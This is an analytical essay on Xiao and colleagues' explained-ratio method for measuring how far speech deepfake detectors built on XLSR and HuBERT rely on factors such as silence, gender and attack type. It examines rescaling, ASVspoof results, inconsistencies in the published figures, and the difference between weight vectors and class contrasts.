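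Xiao and colleagues' own results also count against the assumption that label effects are the same everywhere. If they were, the decision and silence contrasts would be the same in every dataset, and so would the explained ratio. For XLSR before any training on fake speech, the ratio for silence is 14.1% on ASVspoof 2019 but 0.3% on In-the-Wild. Sampling error and rescaling may explain part of the gap, but the more likely reason is that "spoofed" refers to different attacks in the two datasets and "silence" to different pauses. The assumption is needed to treat a contrast from one dataset as the label's effect in general, but not for a ratio within one dataset, where subtraction still removes whatever the labels have in common.

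### How rescaling changes the angle

Before projecting, Xiao and colleagues arrange the contrasts in a table with one row per label and one column per neuron. They convert each column to z-scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then divide each row by its length. Only the z-scoring affects the explained ratio, because it changes the angles by stretching some axes and shrinking others.

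Rescaling each neuron's activations is meant to stop any single neuron from dominating because of its scale, which is a real danger with raw activations. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few dimensions with high variance and means far from zero "completely dominate" cosine similarity in language models, and recommended z-scores. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 models that represent sentences as vectors. In the nine whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, the best alternative to cosine similarity had a rank correlation with the datasets' similarity labels that was 0.055 higher. In the other ten, the gain was 0.001. Scaling every vector to length 1 barely changed the result, while removing the dominant directions nearly eliminated the alternatives' advantage.

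Z-scores are less necessary for coverage values, which all lie between 0 and 1, so no neuron's contrast can exceed 1 however large its activations are. Here, z-scores mainly amplify neurons whose coverage hardly varies, including those whose variation is mostly noise.

How much the ratio changes depends on which rows are used to compute the mean and standard deviation, but Xiao and colleagues do not say which rows they used. If the decision and the factor each have their own table, the decision table has only two rows, with values a and −a in each column. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is |a|, so standardizing reduces every non-zero coordinate to its sign, 1 or −1. In the three-neuron example, the decision vector becomes (−1, 0, 1), if we leave the zero as it is, and the silence contrast becomes (1, 1, −1). The explained ratio rises from 0.42 to 0.67.

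Reducing coordinates to signs also makes the ratio sensitive to noise. If neuron 2's coverage were 0.001 higher for spoofed than for genuine speech, its coordinate in the decision vector would become 1 and the ratio would be 0.11. If it were 0.001 lower, the ratio would be 1.

If all four contrasts share a table, neuron 2 no longer causes this problem. The contrasts of each factor sum to zero, so the column means are already zero and the only change is dividing each column by its standard deviation. The ratio comes to 0.29, but it now depends on which other factors are in the table. Suppose we add gender, and neuron 2 responds to every token from women and none from men. This raises neuron 2's standard deviation relative to the others, which shrinks the part of the silence contrast that lies outside the decision vector.

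| Rows used for the z-scores | Explained ratio for silence |
|---|---|
| No z-scores | 0.42 |
| Decision and silence separately | 0.67 |
| Decision and silence together | 0.29 |
| Decision, silence and gender together | 0.57 |

All four figures come from the same counts for silence and for the decision. Reproducing the published ratios requires checking in the released code which rows the calculation uses. For new work, it seems safest to calculate one standard deviation per neuron from a fixed set of labels, use it for every vector, and also report the ratio without z-scores. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity scores from language models before and after standardising. With Llama 2, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for one set of English sentences and 0.65 for another, so even if standardising makes little difference on one dataset,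 it may matter on another.

### What "shared" requires

Two vectors of equal length belong to the same space only if each coordinate refers to the same neuron of the same trained network in both. A neuron is identified by its layer and its position in that layer. Neuron 17 of layer 5 in HuBERT has no particular connection with neuron 17 of layer 5 in XLSR. Further training can also change what a neuron responds to. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that training a speech model to identify speakers greatly changed its patterns of activity for gender and pitch. The analyst therefore has to recompute both the decision vector and the factor's contrasts for every version of a model.

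Both vectors must also include the same layers. Their dot product is the sum of the dot products for each layer, so overlaps of 0.2 in an early layer and −0.2 in a late one add up to zero. The single ratio then makes silence and the decision look unrelated, although they overlap in both layers. Calculating the ratio separately for each layer would reveal these overlaps.

Centring also matters because coverage is never negative, so all coverage vectors point in broadly similar directions. In the example, the uncentred vectors for genuine speech and silence have a cosine of 0.996. Even unrelated data can show this effect, and for this reason *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) compares raw and standardised random data, including Poisson-distributed counts with a mean of 3. Two long, unrelated lists of such counts have a cosine of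 about 0.75, which falls to about 0 once we subtract the mean. Class contrasts avoid the problem because each is a difference between labels. The analyst must also scale each neuron the same way in the decision vector and in the factor's contrasts, which separate z-scores fail to do.

The two vectors can share a coordinate system even when they are calculated from different audio. Xiao and colleagues calculate the contrasts between types of attack from spoofed recordings alone, and the decision vector from the true labels of both classes.

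### One vector for a whole label

Describing a label with one vector makes the comparison simple, but it hides the variation between recordings. Suppose a neuron is active in 4% of frames in half of the spoofed recordings and in no frames in the other half. If both halves contribute equally many frames for each token, the pooled share is 2%. A neuron that is active in 2% of frames in every spoofed recording has the same share, and so the same coverage. The coverage vector therefore doesn't show that the first neuron could help a detector with only half of the spoofed recordings. Pooling frames also gives long recordings more influence than short ones.

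Xiao and colleagues argue that their space describes the model's behaviour rather than "properties of the data alone". This is true in that each coordinate belongs to a neuron, but the counts also depend on which recordings, sounds and attacks the dataset contains. The vectors summarise whole labels, so individual recordings are not represented in the space. It therefore cannot show whether a particular fake lies close to the genuine recordings, or which factor led the detector to misclassify it. An analyst also cannot remove the influence of silence by subtracting a silence contrast from a recording's activations, because the contrast records how many more tokens each neuron responds to, not how much to change the neuron's activation in a given frame.

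## What did the method find in speech deepfake detectors?

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to two speech models, XLSR and HuBERT, in versions with about 300 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training). Both models learned from unlabelled recordings, by predicting parts of the sound that the training program had hidden. The experiments compare three states of these models:

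- *Frozen* models are as their makers released them, with no training on fake speech.
- *Fine-tuned* models have had further training as detectors, on either ASVspoof 2019 or ASVspoof 5.
- The *post-trained* model has had much broader training on many collections of genuine and fake speech. Xiao and colleagues include only an XLSR of this kind, because no comparable HuBERT exists.

### The recordings

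The two fine-tuning sets differ greatly in recording conditions and size. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes a database of English sentences that 107 people read in a hemi-anechoic chamber, a room built to suppress echoes. Its training set has 20 speakers, 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 fakes from six attack programs. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a database built from crowdsourced speech recorded on many devices. Its training set has 400 speakers, 18,797 genuine recordings and 163,560 fakes.

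Xiao and colleagues treat the two sets as extremes of low and high diversity. That description fits the speakers and microphones better than the attacks. All eight attack programs in the ASVspoof 5 training part are text-to-speech systems, and four of them are variants of two others. The 2019 training part has only six programs, but two of them perform voice conversion, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like another person.

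The ratios come from six sets of recordings:

| Test set | Genuine | Fakes | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, development part | 2,548 | 22,296 | Same six attack programs as the training part |
| ASVspoof 2019, evaluation part | 7,355 | 63,882 | 13 attack programs, 11 of them new |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 14,816 | 133,360 | The same 13 programs, mostly sent through telephone systems |
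| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 14,869 | 519,059 | Several source collections, mostly compressed in formats such as MP3 |
| ASVspoof 5, evaluation part | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 attack programs, seven of them adversarial |
| In-the-Wild | 19,963 | 11,816 | Collected outside the laboratory, with unknown attack programs |

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the sizes of the 2021 evaluation sets in *ASVspoof 2021*, and *Training-Free Deepfake Voice Recognition by Leveraging Large-Scale Pre-Trained Models* (2024) gives the sizes for In-the-Wild. The six sets are not all independent tests. For example, ASVspoof 2021 LA has the same speakers and attack programs as the 2019 evaluation part, so a model that does well on one is more likely to do well on the other.

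### The nine factors

| Factor | What the labels distinguish | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type (two versions) | Kinds of fake, such as text-to-speech and voice conversion | Dataset records |
| Vocoder | The program that produced the final sound | Dataset records |
| Gender | Male and female speakers | Dataset records |
| Codec | Compression formats | Dataset records |
| Transmission | Routes through telephone and internet systems | Dataset records |
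| Silence | Quiet stretches at the start or end, and everything else | The sound |
| HN | Harmonic and noise-like sound | The sound |
| Frequency | Which of four frequency bands are strong | The sound |

Attack type and vocoder describe differences among spoofed recordings, so their contrasts use only those recordings. The other factors, except gender, describe the signal.

The available factors differ between datasets. In-the-Wild does not record how its fakes were made, so the method cannot compute a ratio for attack type there. Transmission matters mainly in ASVspoof 2021 LA, where Liu and colleagues sent genuine and fake recordings through real telephone systems under six conditions and left them untouched in a seventh.

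### Frozen models: silence, gender and attack type

Even without any training on fake speech, the models' decision vectors overlap noticeably with some factors. The figures are per-rank ratios:

| Factor and test set | XLSR | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, ASVspoof 2019 | 14.1% | 13.0% |
| Silence, In-the-Wild | 0.3% | at most 0.5% |
| Gender, all test sets | at most 1.4% | at most 1.4% |
| Attack type, ASVspoof 5 | 19.2% | 29.6% |

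The result for silence is the best evidence that the method detects something real, because silence is the best-known defect of ASVspoof 2019. Gender is a rough check in the other direction, because it should be of little use in telling fake recordings from genuine ones. ASVspoof 2019 has male and female speakers in both groups, and its voice-conversion programs took the speaker's gender into account. The ratio for gender is small, as expected, but Xiao and colleagues give no chance baseline to compare it with.

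However, the finding on silence only loosely matches the known defect, which is the *length* of the silences. The separate counts for each kind of sound largely cancel differences in how often a sound occurs, so if the silent frames in genuine and fake recordings differed only in number, most of these counts would hardly change. The 14.1% is therefore probably due in part to how the silences sound, such as faint room noise in genuine recordings, or to how a long pause affects the model's response to the frames around it. Since such noise may be fair evidence of a genuine recording, the ratio does not show how much of the overlap is a problem.

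The low ratio on In-the-Wild also has more than one possible explanation. Silence may have little to do with which of those recordings are fake, or noisy recordings may have few stretches quiet enough to meet the 30-decibel rule for silence.

ASVspoof 5 results are even harder to interpret, because the organisers removed the non-speech at the start and end of every evaluation recording. The silence factor therefore has little to label, and a low ratio on this dataset is not evidence that a model ignores pauses. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) examined three detectors built on the speech model WavLM, tracing each of their ASVspoof 5 scores back to moments in the recording. One of them, AASIST, often gave weight to stretches without speech and to background sound. Xiao and colleagues' silence factor would miss any such stretch in the middle of a recording.

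### Why overlap with differences among fakes is a warning sign

A detector has to separate genuine speech from every kind of fake. Differences between kinds of fake are irrelevant to that task, so ideally the decision vector would be at right angles to them.

Suppose a detector scores recordings by their position along the decision vector, and genuine recordings average 0, text-to-speech fakes average 4 and voice-conversion fakes average 10. The decision vector then overlaps with the contrast between the two attack types, because voice-conversion fakes are further along it than text-to-speech fakes. A threshold of 5 would catch most voice-conversion fakes and miss most text-to-speech fakes. If the vector were at right angles to the attack contrast, both kinds of fake would have the same average score, and one threshold would suit both.

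The ratios of 19.2% and 29.6% on ASVspoof 5 therefore suggest that these models represent some attacks as much more like genuine speech than others. The signed cosines for XLSR showed that the text-to-speech contrast points partly towards genuine speech and the adversarial contrast partly away from it. This is surprising because five of the seven adversarial attacks are text-to-speech recordings with an added filter. Presumably the filters leave traces that make the recordings less like genuine speech in XLSR's neurons, even if the filters mislead other systems.

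A high ratio can also arise from the mix of fakes in the dataset. Take a space of two dimensions, with genuine speech at (0, 0), voice conversion at (1, 0) and text-to-speech at (0, 1). Both attacks are equally far from genuine speech. If half the fakes are of each kind, the average fake is at (0.5, 0.5), the decision vector is at right angles to the attack contrast (1, −1), and the ratio is 0. If 80% of the fakes are voice conversion, the average moves to (0.8, 0.2), and the ratio becomes

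0.6² / (0.68 × 2) ≈ 0.26.

The model is unchanged, and a classifier with weights (1, 1) would still give both attacks the same score. The warning therefore applies to a detector that follows the difference between the class averages, which a trained detector need not do. Averaging the attack types with equal weight before computing the decision vector would remove this effect. The effect matters most for ASVspoof 2021 DF, where voice conversion accounts for more than 80% of the fakes. It is less likely to explain why HuBERT has a higher ratio than XLSR on ASVspoof 5, since both models processed the same recordings.

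### What fine-tuning changed

Xiao and colleagues report that fine-tuning on either dataset reduces the ratios for attack type and vocoder. The ratios fall most, by up to 18 percentage points, for HuBERT on ASVspoof 5, where the frozen model's ratio was high. They conclude that training "disentangles" the differences among fakes from the decision.

The paper's chart of the changes supports a weaker claim, that training usually lowers these ratios. Several cells show increases, so the drop does not hold for every combination of model, training set and test set.

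Even where the ratio falls, "disentangles" may be too strong a word. Fine-tuning pushes genuine and fake recordings further apart, which lengthens the decision vector. If the added length lies outside the attack subspace, the ratio falls even though the attack component is as large as before. Detecting this would require the unnormalised components.

For gender, by contrast, fine-tuning raises the ratio on most test sets. The increases are mostly larger after training on ASVspoof 2019 (31% male, 69% female) for XLSR, and after training on ASVspoof 5 (47% male, 53% female) for HuBERT. Because the less balanced set does not consistently produce the larger increase, Xiao and colleagues rule out the imbalance as the main cause and suggest that each model associates gender with different acoustic properties.

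There was little reason to suspect the gender imbalance, though ruling it out is reasonable. If 69% of both the genuine recordings and the fakes come from women, gender doesn't help tell them apart. It helps only if the gender split differs between the two classes, either overall or within a subset such as one attack type. The overall percentages don't show whether it does.

The signal factors (codec, transmission, silence, HN and frequency) also tend to rise, silence most of all. They rise more after training on ASVspoof 2019 than on ASVspoof 5. Xiao and colleagues attribute this difference to the diversity of the recordings. They explain that a property such as silence can correlate with the labels throughout the uniform 2019 recordings, while more varied recordings break that correlation.

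This is plausible, and the 2019 silence defect is a clear example, but comparing these two training sets cannot show that diversity is the cause. ASVspoof 5 also has about seven times as many training recordings, different attack programs and a different source of speech. A more direct experiment would keep the number of recordings and the attacks constant and vary only the speakers and devices.

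One reported result also counts against the general conclusion that diverse training stops any single signal factor from dominating. After training on ASVspoof 5, the diverse set, HuBERT's ratio for HN on the 2019 development recordings rose by 11.8 points, compared with 2.7 for XLSR. An increase of 11.8 points is large by the standards of these experiments. Xiao and colleagues interpret it as a difference in how sensitive the models are to the structure of the spectrum. The same training data can evidently suppress a shortcut in one model but not in another.

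### The silence that remains after post-training

Post-training comes closer to what a builder would want. The gender ratio returns to nearly zero, and the ratios for HN and frequency stay within 1.6 points of their frozen values. On ASVspoof 2019, the ratio for attack type falls from 4.4% to 1.7%. But the ratio for silence rises by 8.1 points on ASVspoof 2019, from the frozen 14.1% to about 22%, and by 5.3 points on ASVspoof 2021 DF.

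Xiao and colleagues conclude that the silence shortcut persists "even under diverse training". How surprising this is depends on the training data. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) did the post-training, described in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, on over 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of synthetic or otherwise processed speech in more than a hundred languages. Their training data included ASVspoof 2019, both 2021 sets and ASVspoof 5. They used the validation files only to choose the best version of each model and trained on the rest, which would include the official test recordings.

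So the remaining overlap appears on recordings that the model was trained on, with their labels. If silence separates the classes in those recordings, the model may well have learned to represent them that way. The model card SpeechAntiSpoofingBenchmarks' *Wav2Vec2-Large-AntiDeepfake*, for a copy of one of Ge and colleagues' models, strictly prohibits evaluation on these ASVspoof sets because they were used in training. That rule concerns error rates, which look better on recordings the model was trained on. The ratio describes the model, so measuring it on training data is legitimate, but the result cannot show that the shortcut carries over to new recordings.

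On the other hand, ASVspoof 2019 supplies only about half a percent of the processed speech in post-training, so it seems unlikely that it alone taught the model to use silence. Other datasets in the mixture may share the defect, or the model may have kept an overlap from before training. In-the-Wild would be a better dataset to check, since Ge and colleagues kept it out of training. Their post-trained models do well on it, and the best has an equal error rate of 1.23%, so whatever they learned about silence did not prevent them from working on unfamiliar recordings.

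The baseline for these changes is also unclear. Ge and colleagues' published results cover XLS-R models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, but none with 300 million. The most similar models they cover at that size are MMS-300M, another multilingual model of the same design, and a large version of wav2vec 2.0. If Xiao and colleagues used one of these, the difference from frozen XLSR reflects both post-training and a different starting model. Measuring the same model immediately before and after post-training would separate the two effects.

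### A cosine that does not fit the ratio

The signed cosines provide a check on the explained ratios. In XLSR on ASVspoof 5, the text-to-speech contrast had a cosine of 0.73 with the direction for genuine speech, which lies on the same line as the decision vector. This contrast alone therefore accounts for 0.73², or 53%, of the decision vector's squared length. The attack subspace includes this contrast, and adding the other attack types cannot reduce the overlap, so the explained ratio for attack type must be at least 53%.

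Wang and colleagues (2024) list three attack types: text-to-speech, voice conversion and adversarial. Three labels give at most two dimensions, so the effective rank is at most 2 and the per-rank ratio must be at least 0.53/2, or about 27%. Xiao and colleagues report 19.2%, so the two published figures cannot both describe the same vectors. A per-rank ratio of 19.2% allows an explained ratio of at most 38.4% and a cosine of at most 0.62.

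Several things could account for this:

- *Scaling.* The cosines and the ratios may come from vectors with different z-scores. In the three-neuron example, the choice of rows more than doubled the ratio for silence, so this could easily produce the gap.
- *The comparison group.* The text-to-speech direction behind the cosine may be a contrast with all other recordings, including the genuine ones, while the factor's contrasts use only fakes.
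- *More labels.* A ratio of 19.2% would be possible if the effective rank were at least 2.8, which requires four or more labels. Splitting the adversarial attacks by filter would supply them.
- *A mix-up between models.* A cosine of 0.73 is compatible with HuBERT's 29.6%.

Different scaling seems the most likely explanation, since it requires no mistake in the labels, but this can't be confirmed or ruled out without the code. If the cosine is right, XLSR's ratio is at least 27%, and its apparent advantage over HuBERT on this factor shrinks from more than 10 points to less than 3.

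There is a similar mismatch on ASVspoof 2021 DF. After fine-tuning on ASVspoof 2019, the cosine between text-to-speech and genuine speech is 0.4459 in XLSR and 0.2433 in HuBERT. If the only attack types are text-to-speech and voice conversion, the ratios are the squares of these cosines, 19.9% and 5.9%, which differ by 14 points. The reported difference is 6.8 points. Here the labels could easily explain the mismatch, since Liu and colleagues describe some attacks in the related LA set as hybrids of text-to-speech and voice conversion. A third label for hybrids could raise the effective rank to nearly 2, which would roughly halve the difference if the extra dimension captured little of the decision vector.

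### Do lower ratios go with fewer errors?

Xiao and colleagues also test whether the ratios are related to error rates. If overlap with differences among fakes is harmful, the detector with the lower ratio should make fewer errors than another with the same training. They compare fine-tuned XLSR and HuBERT for each combination of training set, test set and factor (vocoder or either version of attack type). The model with the lower ratio has the lower equal error rate in 18 of 22 comparisons.

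This looks like strong support until one sees the error rates themselves, given here in percent:

| Test set | XLSR, trained on 2019 | HuBERT, trained on 2019 | XLSR, trained on 5 | HuBERT, trained on 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 15.75 | 16.69 |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 5.37 | 7.66 | 19.33 | 20.16 |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 3.81 | 5.91 | 10.86 | 16.10 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 17.98 | 22.47 | 5.69 | 10.05 |

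XLSR has the lower error rate in all eight pairs. The 22 comparisons reuse these pairs with different factors, so always picking XLSR would have been right in all 22. The lower ratio predicted the lower error rate in 18 of them, which means only that XLSR had the lower ratio in those 18.

In effect, the test compares two models that differ in one consistent direction, so any other consistent difference between them would fit the error rates equally well. One such difference may be their training data. *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Ali, Adupa and colleagues, 2026) attributes XLSR's success to training on over 400,000 hours of speech in dozens of languages. The large HuBERT model was trained on 60,000 hours. The paper also notes that XLSR's original training data may overlap with the speech used to build ASVspoof 5, which could help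 it on that test set in particular.

The relationship between error rate and overlap is less consistent when the same model is compared after different training. XLSR makes far fewer errors on ASVspoof 2019 after training on that dataset (0.25%) than after training on ASVspoof 5 (15.75%), and the same holds for both 2021 sets. Yet training on ASVspoof 2019 generally produces larger increases in overlap with silence and other signal factors. Silence could still be a harmful shortcut, because a shortcut reduces errors wherever the test data share it. A low error rate therefore cannot show that a detector is free of shortcuts, and whether error rate should rise or fall with overlap depends on the factor and the test set.

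#### The exception on ASVspoof 2021 DF

In three of the four comparisons that went against the prediction, the two ratios differed by less than 2 points. In the fourth, which compared models trained on ASVspoof 2019, XLSR's ratio for attack type on ASVspoof 2021 DF was 6.8 points higher than HuBERT's, but its error rate was lower (3.81% against 5.91%).

Xiao and colleagues explain this by the mix of fakes. Voice conversion makes up more than 80% of them and has an error rate of about 5%, compared with about 10% for text-to-speech, so the overall figure mostly reflects voice conversion. They argue that XLSR is actually worse than HuBERT at detecting text-to-speech, which is consistent with XLSR's higher cosine between text-to-speech and genuine speech and with its score distribution.

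The explanation is sensible, but the figures of 5% for voice conversion and 10% for text-to-speech cannot both be XLSR's equal error rates. If the genuine recordings are the same, an overall equal error rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates for the separate attack types, and XLSR's overall rate is only 3.81%. At the threshold for that rate, XLSR rejects 3.81% of genuine recordings and accepts 3.81% of fakes. If its separate rates were 5% and 10%, a threshold that rejected so few genuine recordings would accept at least 5% of the voice-conversion fakes and 10% of the text-to-speech fakes, and therefore more than 5% of all fakes. The two figures would fit HuBERT, which has an overall rate of 5.91%, or they may be rough averages over both models. Separate rates for each model and attack type would show directly whether XLSR is worse at text-to-speech.

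If it is, the exception is better evidence for the method than most of the 18 agreements, because the ratio would have revealed a weakness that doesn't show in the overall error rate. Someone building a detector would want the ratio to do this. But the mix of fakes affects the other comparisons too, and some of the agreements might disappear if each attack type counted equally.

#### A better test

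A convincing test needs many models, so that the ratio can vary independently of any one model's general quality. Ali and colleagues have already measured suitable error rates. They froze 20 speech models, trained the same simple classifier on top of each with ASVspoof 2019, and tested the resulting detectors on eight datasets. If the ratios were calculated for the same 20 models, they could be rank-correlated with the error rates for each factor and dataset.

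One of their results can separate the effect of a lower ratio from the effect of using XLSR. The large HuBERT model had a higher error rate than XLSR on seven of the eight datasets, but a lower one on ASVspoof 2021 LA (10.0% against 14.1%). If overlap with differences among fakes causes errors, HuBERT's ratios for attack type and vocoder should tend to be lower than XLSR's on that dataset.

A strong correlation would still not show the role of individual factors, because detectors can reach similar error rates in different ways. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, the three detectors performed similarly on ASVspoof 5, but AASIST often responded to stretches without speech, another concentrated on brief flaws in individual speech sounds, and the third concentrated on word boundaries and irregularities in the spectrum. The study supported these descriptions by masking the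 cues. Xiao and colleagues did not perform this kind of intervention for any of their nine factors.

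## Which vector should stand for the decision?

Xiao and colleagues compute all their ratios with the same kind of decision vector, the difference between spoofed and genuine recordings according to their true labels. One could instead use the weight vector of a trained detector's final layer or the gradient of its score. The formula for the explained ratio works with any of the three, but the resulting ratios can differ greatly for the same detector and factor.

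### Weights, gradients and class contrasts

The *weight vector* exists whenever the classifier's last step is linear. If the final layer gives one score per class, the decision vector is the weight vector for "spoofed" minus the one for "genuine", because the decision depends only on the difference between the scores. This vector describes how the classifier turns activations into a decision.

If there are non-linear steps between the activations and the score, no single weight vector describes them all, and the *gradient* takes its place. It lists how fast the score changes with each activation, starting from a particular input. Suppose the score is the larger of two activations. The gradient is then (1, 0) for an input with activations (3, 1), and (0, 1) for an input with activations (1, 3). A factor that lies along the first axis has an explained ratio of 1 for the first input and 0 for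 the second. Averaging the gradients gives a ratio of 0.5, which is wrong for both inputs, so it is better to calculate a ratio for each input and report the spread. (A related method, Concept Energy, uses the gradient of the loss, the error that training reduces, instead of the score.)

The *class contrast* requires only activations and labels. It is the only candidate for a frozen speech model, which produces no score or decision. An analyst could train a linear classifier on the model's activations, but the weights would describe that classifier, and a different training method might produce different weights. A contrast computed from true labels describes how genuine and spoofed recordings differ inside the model, not a detector's decisions.

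Xiao and colleagues also use this contrast for their fine-tuned detectors, although these do make decisions. Each detector has a small back-end that reduces the speech model's output to 128 numbers per frame, averages them over time and produces two scores. The ratio does not use the back-end's weights, so replacing the back-end with one that ignored silence would change the detector's decisions but not the ratios.

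The back-end's weights apply to the speech model's output, whereas the published ratios use the coverage of neurons inside the model. An analyst who used those weights to represent the decision would therefore also have to recalculate the factor's contrasts from average activations at the back-end's input.

### True labels and predicted labels

For a trained detector, a contrast between *predicted* labels represents the decision more closely. For example, suppose a detector has two activations and classifies 100 genuine and 100 spoofed recordings. The first activation is 1 if the opening silence is short and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the recording contains a trace of synthesis and 0 otherwise. All the spoofed recordings and none of the genuine ones contain the trace. The silence is short in 80 of the spoofed recordings and 20 of the genuine ones. The detector uses only the first activation,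 so it labels a recording as spoofed whenever the opening silence is short.

| Decision vector | Value | Share on the silence axis |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast between true labels | (0.6, 1) | 26% |
| Contrast between predicted labels | (1, 0.6) | 74% |
| Weight vector | (1, 0) | 100% |

The contrast between true labels consists mostly of the trace, which this detector ignores. The contrast between predicted labels is closer to the weight vector but still contains some of the trace, because most recordings with a short silence also have the trace.

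Predicted labels help less as the detector improves. A perfect detector's predictions match the true labels, so the two contrasts are identical whatever the detector relies on. XLSR fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019 has an error rate of only 0.25% on that dataset, so predicted labels would hardly change the ratios there. Its error rate on ASVspoof 5 is 17.98%, so the change could be substantial.

### Why good weights differ from the class contrast

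Weights and contrasts can differ even when the classifier is as accurate as a linear classifier can be. Suppose the class difference is (1, 0), and within each class both activations have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The weights that best separate the classes are the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix multiplied by the class difference:

[[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]⁻¹ (1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

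The second axis contains none of the class contrast, but it holds 0.64/1.64, or 39%, of the squared weight.

The second activation is useful because it helps remove noise from the first. Suppose the second measures only background noise, while the first combines a trace of synthesis with 0.8 times the same noise and some unrelated variation. Subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first removes the background noise. The gap between the class averages stays at 1, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the equal error rate falls from 31% to 20%.

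The scale of the activations also affects weights and contrasts differently. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) multiplied the informative axis of a two-dimensional toy dataset by 1,000. The class difference along that axis grew by the same factor, but the classifier's weight on it shrank, because a larger activation needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the score. Rescaling neurons before calculating the ratio therefore tends to push weight-based and contrast-based ratios in opposite directions.

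### Encoding directions and readout directions

The distinction comes from brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on readings from many sensors to identify what a person is doing or seeing. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against treating the weights as a map of where the relevant brain activity occurs. A surgeon who did so might cut the wrong tissue. In one of their examples, the class averages differ by (3, 0) and the second sensor is almost uncorrelated with the class (0.04), yet the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so 80% of the squared weight falls on the sensor that contains no information about the class. These weights are still right for classification, because using both sensors raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

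Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, and the direction in which a signal appears in the data a pattern. Work on neural networks often speaks of decoding and encoding directions. A *readout direction* recovers a property from the activations, and an *encoding direction* describes how the activations change when the property changes. For a classifier with a single score, weights w convert to a pattern a as follows:

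a = Σw / var(score)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over all the data. Each entry of a is the covariance between one activation and the score, divided by the score's variance. In the noise example, the formula turns the weights (1, −0.8) into a multiple of the class difference, (1, 0).

The same calculation gives the class contrast when a two-class label replaces the score. With the detector's own score, it gives a version of the contrast between predicted labels that also takes account of how high each recording scored. Haufe and colleagues write that weights are proportional to patterns only if the channels are uncorrelated. In general the channels also need equal variances, because the formula multiplies each weight by its channel's variance.

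These differences can be large in real networks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 linear probes on two language models to predict which activations from step-by-step reasoning would lead to the correct answer when inserted into a run that had to answer directly. The patterns were almost identical to the class contrasts, with a median cosine of 0.99, but the median cosine between patterns and weights was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other (9% and 5% when squared).

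The weights were also less stable than the contrasts. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights in the two models, and 0.99 for the contrasts. A ratio based on weights may therefore need several training runs to be reliable.

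*Encoding* and *decoding* also name two kinds of probe, a distinction that *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) brings from neuroscience to the study of networks. The usual probes are decoders, which predict a property from activations. Encoders predict activations from a property, and show how much of the activations' variance the property explains. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) likewise argues that the two kinds answer complementary questions.

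In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn an encoding direction and a readout direction for each concept, without labels. They treat activations as a sum of encoding directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept, plus noise and a constant. A readout direction recovers the strength of one concept if it is at right angles to the noise and to the encoding direction of every other concept. They observe that many earlier studies used readout directions for tasks that call for encoding directions, such as measuring a concept's influence on the output.

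#### Which directions to compare

The same choice arises for the factor. In the noise example, noise adds 0.8 to the first activation for every 1 it adds to the second, so the contrast between noisy and quiet recordings points along (0.8, 1). The readout direction for noise is (0, 1), because the second activation measures noise directly. There are four ways to compare the decision with the noise:

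| Decision vector | Direction for noise | Explained ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Class contrast, (1, 0) | Contrast, (0.8, 1) | 0.39 |
| Weights, (1, −0.8) | Readout, (0, 1) | 0.39 |
| Weights, (1, −0.8) | Contrast, (0.8, 1) | 0 |
| Class contrast, (1, 0) | Readout, (0, 1) | 0 |

In this example the noise is equally strong in both classes, and the weights cancel its effect on the score, so the two zeros are correct. Projecting the weights onto the noise contrast tests whether the score changes with the noise, and projecting the class contrast onto the noise readout tests whether the classes differ in noise. The two ratios of 0.39 arise only because noise and the trace of synthesis affect the same activation.

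Xiao and colleagues compare the contrast for each factor with the contrast between the classes. Their ratio can therefore be high for a factor that involves the same neurons as the class difference, even if that factor is equally common in both classes and has no effect on the detector's score.

As Pahde and colleagues describe it, Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV, takes the dot product of the gradient and a concept direction for each example of the concept, then reports the share of examples for which the product is positive. The concept direction was traditionally the weight vector of a linear classifier, but Pahde and colleagues use an encoding direction instead. This corresponds to the third row of the table, though even there the ratio does not measure the size of the effect, which also depends on how much the factor varies in the data.

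### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

The main earlier method based on weight vectors was designed for image classifiers. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why a network labels a picture as, say, a living room by expressing the final layer's weight vector for that class in terms of simpler concepts such as "wall" and "sofa".

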